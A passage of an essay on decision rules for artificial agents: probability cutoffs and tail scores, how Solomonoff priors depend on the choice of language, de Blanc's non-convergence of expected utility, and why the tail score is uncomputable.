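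This difficulty arises only when the answer must be exact and the rewards have many digits. If each of 70 steps pays either 0 or 1, there are only 71 possible totals. If the 70 rewards are unrelated amounts, there can be 2⁷⁰, or about 10²¹. But the machine can round each reward to the nearest cent, which changes any total, and therefore the tail score, by at most 35 cents over 70 steps. If every reward is between $0 and $1,000, rounding leaves about seven million possible totals. For a fixed plan, the machine can therefore approximate the tail score with little computation, though the approximation can't settle ties or very close choices.

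Recent work on related scores also relies on approximation. *Policy Newton methods for Distortion Riskmetrics* (2025) studies a broad class of scores that reweight a distribution, including the tail score, and improves a plan by small adjustments. Such methods can stop at a plan that no small adjustment improves, even if a very different plan would be better. The cutoff makes this more likely. If t is 0.01 and the agent has a 0.001 chance of a great success, an adjustment that doubles the chance doesn't change the tail score, so the method doesn't favor it. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes it as an open question whether dynamic programming that tracks whole distributions can optimize any score other than an expected utility when there is no final step and later rewards count for less.

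### Applying the cutoff at every step

A designer could make planning easier by applying the rule at each step instead of to the total. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) uses scores built this way, which satisfy dynamic programming equations. A risk measure is time-consistent if its later evaluations don't overturn earlier ones. According to *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020), earlier work showed that the only time-consistent risk measures are those that apply a fixed measure repeatedly.

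But the verdict of a probability cutoff then depends on how long a step is, just as it depended on how the agent grouped her button presses. Suppose a machine runs a risk of 0.0005 per minute of causing an accident, and the cutoff t is 0.01. If the machine plans minute by minute, it ignores the accident however long it runs, but if it plans hour by hour, the risk at each step is about 0.03, so it counts the accident.

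### Do the probabilities depend on a language?

All these calculations take the machine's probabilities as given. A machine that has to assign its own probabilities in an unknown world needs initial ones to start from, called a prior. In 1964, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed treating each hypothesis as a computer program and giving shorter programs more weight. AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal artificial agent, uses a prior of this kind.

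The length of a program depends on the programming language. Suppose a hypothesis takes 40 bits to write in one language and 60 in another, and each extra bit halves its weight. Its weight is about one in a trillion in the first language and one in a quintillion in the second. A machine that applies Monton's threshold would therefore count the hypothesis if it used the first language and ignore it if it used the second.

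This doesn't contradict the invariance proofs, which concern different descriptions of the same probabilities, because the two machines have different probabilities. Expected utility theory is affected too, since the hypothesis gets about a million times as much weight in one language as in the other. A standard result limits such differences to a fixed factor for any two languages, because a program can translate one into the other. But that factor can be large, and a threshold can fall anywhere between the probabilities that the two languages give the same hypothesis.

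Evidence doesn't always remove the difference. If two hypotheses both predict everything the machine has observed, the ratio between their probabilities stays the same as in the prior. An example is the pair of hypotheses that a stranger has magical powers he has never used and that he has none.

### A finite score where expected utility has none

Priors over programs also create a problem for expected utility, which de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proves. His agent gives every computable hypothesis that fits its data a positive probability, and some computable function sets a minimum for each of these probabilities. If its utility function is computable and has no upper or lower limit, its expected utilities don't converge. The proof has four main steps:

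1. For each number x, look at the first x programs and find the largest output that any of them produces. As x rises, this record infinitely often exceeds the value of any given computable function.
2. For each program that produces an output, construct a hypothesis that fits the data and leads to a utility, positive or negative, at least as large as that output.
3. The minimum probabilities are computable, so the probabilities of these hypotheses can't shrink fast enough to keep up with the record outputs.
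4. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore contribute an amount of at least 1 or at most −1 to the expected utility, and a sum with infinitely many such terms can't settle on a value.

This also limits Baumann's reply to Pascal's mugger, which is that the probability should fall faster than the promised utility rises. No prior of this kind can make the probability fall that fast for every promise.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc 2009) extends the result to an agent that interacts with its environment over time and whose utility depends only on what it perceives. De Blanc lists several ways to avoid the result, including a smaller set of hypotheses and an uncomputable utility function, and suggests that a bounded utility function may be the simplest.

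A cutoff restores a finite value, though it isn't on his list. Suppose each hypothesis leads to some finite utility and the probabilities sum to one. Then for any threshold t between 0 and ½, some range from −M to M contains more than 1 − t of the probability. Less than t lies below the range and less than t above it, so trimming removes everything outside it. The tail score is an average of what remains, so it lies between −M and M. A similar argument works for stochastic discounting. The tiebreaker still fails, because it uses the expected utilities that de Blanc showed to be undefined.

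A machine can't always calculate a score, even when the score is finite. If an algorithm could calculate the tail score to within $100 for every prior of this kind, we could use it to find out whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do in general. For any given program, we can choose a language whose first program runs it and, if it stops, predicts a payoff of $1,000. The next nine programs predict a payoff of zero. The first program has a weight of ½, the second ¼, and so on. The agent leaves out any program that never produces a prediction, since it isn't a hypothesis, and rescales the weights of the rest.

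With t at 0.01, if the program stops, the $1,000 payoff has a probability of at least one half, and the tail score is about $500. If the program never stops, a payoff of zero has a probability above 0.99, and the tail score is zero. We could therefore use an algorithm that computes the tail score to within $100 to determine whether the program stops.

Bounded utilities don't solve this problem either. If every payoff in the example is between zero and $1,000, the expected payoff is at least $500 in one case and at most about $2 in the other, so calculating it would also reveal whether the program stops.

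A real machine could in principle run every program for a fixed number of steps, drop those that haven't produced an answer by then, and calculate the tail score from the rest. But the designer would have to choose both the time limit and the language, and either choice could move a hypothesis across the threshold.
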